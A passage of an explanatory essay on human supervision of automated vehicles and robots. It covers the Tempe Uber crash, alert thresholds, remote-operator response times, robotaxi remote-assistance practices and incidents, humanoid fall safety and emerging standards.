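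Telling operators about a limit is a weak safeguard when the machine could enforce it. In an example Sumwalt gave the Senate, Tesla told owners that Autopilot was for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic, but the software let them switch it on anywhere with adequate lane markings. In a fatal crash in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The NTSB then asked manufacturers to build such limits into their systems. Five described the steps they were taking, but Tesla replied that such limits did not apply because the driver decides where to use the system.

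ATG's software enforced the edge of the map but left the weather limits to the operator. A lamp beside the silver engagement button, for example, could have lit up whenever Volvo's factory braking functions were off. Training would then have had to explain only the lamp, and the operator would have had a reminder at the start of every run.

Operators still need to be taught some of the automation's limits, and what they learn goes out of date. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, recertifies its remote staff every six months, according to its reply to the same senator. Zoox says in its reply that it gives staff extra training whenever it updates their tools or expands its service area. Neither practice would have been enough in Tempe, where the software in the crash car was apparently six days old. It would be better to retest operators whenever an update changes what the machine does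 in an emergency, even if their screens look the same.

Unlike instruction, a display takes the eyes of an operator sitting in the vehicle off the road, and in Tempe a full display would only have repeated the software's mistake. The most useful signal would have been a light low in the windscreen or a vibration in the seat, meaning that the software was unsure about something ahead or was holding back its brakes. A designer can test such a signal by planting errors in a simulator and measuring how many errors operators catch and how much of the time they look at the road. A display that helps operators catch more errors by drawing their eyes from the road may not be worth having.

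A remote operator has no windscreen and sees the scene only on a screen. The difficulty is then directing the operator to the right machine at the right moment.

Operators' attention has to be checked separately in either setting. The NTSB noticed that a slot just below ATG's tablet in the Volvo could have held a phone in the driver's view but out of the camera's, although nobody established that Vasquez used it. Companies now control the workplace more closely. May Mobility says in its reply that it keeps phones out of reach, blocks video streaming on workstations, and gives operators a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's reply mentions software that detects inattentive operators. Measures like these remove distractions, but they don't make it any easier to watch a machine that rarely fails. A gaze monitor also registers only where the eyes point, and more than a quarter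 of the drivers on Victor's test track hit an object they were looking at. A company can test whether operators are thinking about the scene by staging a harmless hazard during an ordinary shift and timing their response.

### False alarms and missed hazards

If the system sounds an alert or brakes whenever it detects a possible hazard, many of those responses will be false alarms. Basic decision theory gives a way to set how likely a hazard must be before the system responds.

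Let *p* be the chance that a suspected hazard is real, *L* the harm that acting would avert if the hazard is real, and *C* the harm that acting would cause if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). If hitting a pedestrian is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary hard stop, the machine should stop hard for anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a pedestrian in its path.

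For a hard stop, *C* depends mostly on what is behind the car. ATG's car had two radars and two cameras facing backwards, yet the braking rule that the NTSB describes is the same whether the road behind is empty or another car is following closely. When the road behind is empty, a false hard stop causes a second of discomfort and some tyre wear, so the risk of a rear-end collision justifies holding back only when another vehicle is following.

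Milder responses have a smaller *C*, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them. Suppose ATG's software had started slowing the car at 2 m/s², a rate a driver might use for a red light, as soon as Herzberg's label became unstable 3.8 seconds before impact. Even if neither the software nor Vasquez had done anything else, the car would have reached her path almost a second later, at about 24 mph. She would have walked about five feet further in the extra time. The drawback is that the car would have slowed whenever its classifier was unsure, and ATG could have used its logs to work out how often that would happen.

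The harm from false alerts is harder to estimate because it accumulates. One false alert does little harm, but after a hundred, the operator learns to ignore the next one. The designer therefore has to measure how operators respond to alerts as well as how the software performs. The invented figures below illustrate possible results for three settings of the same alert.

| False alerts per hour | Hazards that trigger an alert in time | Alerts that operators act on | Hazards handled |
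|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| 30 | 98% | 50% | 49% |

The most sensitive setting is the worst of the three, although it looks best on the second column alone. The first two columns come from replaying recorded trips at each setting, which is easy for a company that has driven one route as often as ATG had. Filling in the third means testing people in a simulator for something like a full shift, with realistically rare hazards, because a twenty-minute session would miss most of the loss of trust. The designer should also test at the speeds at which the machine will work. ATG's tests after the crash were slower.

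### A time budget for one robot

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying supplies along a hospital corridor at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a person steps out of a doorway 3 metres ahead and stops. The robot can brake at 1.5 m/s². A remote operator is watching eight such robots on a wall of screens.

The table's network delay of a quarter of a second each way is the median for Waymo's staff abroad, according to the company's reply. The other times are assumptions that are fairly favorable to the operator.

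| Step | Operator stops the robot | Robot stops itself |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the person | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Send the alert and video | 0.25 s | – |
| Turn to the right screen | 1.0 s | – |
| Understand the scene | 1.5 s | – |
| Decide and press stop | 0.5 s | – |
| Send the command | 0.25 s | – |
| Calculate the stop | – | 0.1 s |
| **Time before braking** | **3.7 s** | **0.3 s** |
| Distance before braking | 5.55 m | 0.45 m |
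| Distance while braking | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| **Total distance** | **6.3 m** | **1.2 m** |

The robot stops itself with 1.8 metres to spare. If it relies on the operator, it reaches the person after two seconds, about half a second after the operator starts looking at the right screen. If the person were walking towards the robot at the same speed instead of standing still, the operator would need more than 13 metres.

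Most of the delay comes from the operator's own reaction time. Eliminating network delay would save half a second and still leave a stopping distance of about 5.5 metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way network delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, a worst case of 500, and no federal limit. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote steering dangerous. But when the operator first has to notice and understand a problem, moving the job from the Philippines to Arizona would save only about a fifth of a second out of several.

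The table implies that a person can be the emergency safeguard only if the machine reliably detects hazards from further away than *v* × *T* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *a* its braking rate and *T* the total time between detection and the start of braking. With 3 metres of warning and an operator who takes 3.7 seconds to respond, the robot must go no faster than about 0.75 metres per second, half its normal speed.

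That assumes the operator is free, but someone watching eight robots often isn't. If each robot needs thirty seconds of help every ten minutes, the operator is busy 40 per cent of the time. When requests arrive at random, the average wait is the busy fraction times the length of a request, divided by twice the idle fraction, which here comes to ten seconds. A robot relying on that operator could move at only about 20 centimetres per second. With sixteen robots, the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time and the average wait is a minute, six times as long as with eight.

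Training can't shorten a ten-second wait for an operator enough to deal with a two-second emergency, so the robot has to make emergency stops itself. The operator can still make decisions that the robot can wait for while standing still, such as whether to go round a blocked corridor, whether a spill is safe to cross, or whether someone sitting on the floor needs a nurse. For each of these, the designer has to check that the robot can safely stay where it is for longer than the slowest likely answer would take.

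### How robotaxi companies divide the work

Most robotaxi companies have settled on this division, distinguishing *remote assistance*, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. In its reply to the senator, Waymo explains that so few agents can be enough because they answer individual requests, usually within seconds, instead of watching the cars, and because the car's software resolves most of its questions before an agent responds. Waymo states that it did not design these requests to help avoid collisions as they happen.

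A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how emergency braking can be separated from dealing with the aftermath. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. A remote agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Tesla is an exception, because it also lets its remote staff drive, which it describes in its reply as a last resort. A remote operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then can go no faster than 10 mph. The speed limit has kept impacts slow but has not prevented crashes. According to Electrek (2026), a remote operator was driving in three of the 22 crashes that Tesla had reported for its automated system. In July 2025 an operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, after the software would not go forward and the safety monitor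 in the car asked for help. In January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph, which Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also reports. Tesla has not disclosed its network delay, but a car at 9 mph covers four metres a second, so a delay of a quarter of a second each way would add two metres of travel on top of the operator's reaction time.

Nobody outside Tesla can turn the three crashes in 22 into a rate, though the number sounds high for something the company describes as rare. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often people intervene, which an outsider would also need to know to estimate how long a vehicle waits for help. Motional reports that its training lasts about 60 days; ATG's operators had three weeks. Motional also reports that unusual stationary obstacles have fallen from about 90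 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. Zoox reports that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the staff can't keep up, which is the right response to the queue in the hospital example.

Slower decisions can also go wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students. The car's software prompted a remote agent to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past it without hitting anyone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary and does not explain the mistake.

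The senator's office suggested that the agent might have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The agent was in Michigan, while Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when the car is standing still. The office makes a stronger point when it says that the companies had promised their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. In Austin the car was behaving correctly until it followed a person's wrong answer.

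This suggests adding a second test to Aurora's, which keeps the human silent. In the second, the tester should supply wrong answers and count how often the machine acts on them. An answer that sets a stopped vehicle moving should be checked more carefully than one that keeps it still, perhaps by a second agent whenever the sensor data conflicts with the first agent's answer.

However, a stopped vehicle can also cause problems. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new state law allows penalties when a driverless vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than half an hour, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car at 2 mph from the lane of a fast road to the shoulder, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

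None of this alone would have saved Herzberg. Remote assistance works when the software detects that it needs help, and ATG's software acted on its wrong forecasts until it was too late to request any. A company that replaces a human who watches the road with one who responds to requests has accepted that the vehicle must catch its own mistakes when there is little time to react. The independent braking system then matters more than it did when an operator was supposed to be watching.

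### Robots that can fall

A car that brakes or loses power comes to a stop upright, but a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep making corrections. The draft ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

Cutting the power, as a traditional emergency stop does, can make things worse for such a robot. A 65-kilogram humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 73 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, it releases about 510 joules, seven times as much, and it can land on anyone within its own height. It would be better for the robot to stop walking while still balancing, then kneel or sit before the power is cut. This takes longer than braking a wheeled robot, so the distance in the hospital example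 would grow.

The operator then needs two stop controls, one that halts the robot and one that removes its power, and has to know when each is dangerous. Someone who learned on wheeled robots that the red button is always safe will be wrong about this robot. This is the same kind of mistake as assuming that a Volvo's braking works in every mode, and the designer can test for it the same way, by staging an event and asking the operator what each button will do.

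Standards bodies are still writing the safety rules for balancing robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reported that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 with clearer guidelines and new classifications, according to an industry official quoted by The Robot Report. But it excludes uses where the public has access. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks and mobile robots in warehouses, though Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that it doesn't fit falls and balance recovery. A new draft standard for balancing robots is meant to fill that gap. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, so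 the standard would be finished around the middle of 2028.

Even then, the standard will not cover the robots that depend most on people. The ISO draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that a remote worker steers around someone's kitchen is excluded for both reasons. ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots outside industry.

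For road vehicles, two documents are closer to the problem in Tempe. SAE J3018 gives guidance on testing prototype automated vehicles on public roads with a person as the fallback. UL 4600 calls for the developer of an autonomous product to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Tests like those in the first table provide the kind of evidence that a safety case needs, including evidence that an operator will respond in time.

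### Limits that nobody can list

ATG's engineers could have stated the limits of their emergency braking in a few sentences. Many newer robots move under *learned control policies*, neural networks that engineers train on demonstrations or in simulation instead of writing rules. The makers of such a robot may know that it usually steps around people and sometimes doesn't, but be unable to state the conditions under which it fails.

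One response is to limit the learned policy with a few written rules, such as a maximum speed near people and a halt whenever a separate sensor detects something too close. Operators can learn those rules exactly, and testers can check them. This works less well for a legged robot, because the learned policy may also keep it upright, and overriding the policy at the wrong moment could make the robot fall.

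For the rest, operators have to learn from examples. Waymo's reply describes training its staff on recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns remote sessions that went badly into simulations. This fits the earlier finding that supervisors stay more alert after they have seen the automation fail. But past failures don't show operators what a new kind of failure will look like.

A maker can also give operators a failure rate. If a robot gets through *n* staged encounters without a failure, its maker can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. For 3,000 encounters, that is less than one failure in a thousand. This applies only to encounters like the staged ones. Three thousand crossings by people on foot would be little evidence of how the robot handles a person pushing a bicycle, so the operator should know which kinds of encounter the tests left out.
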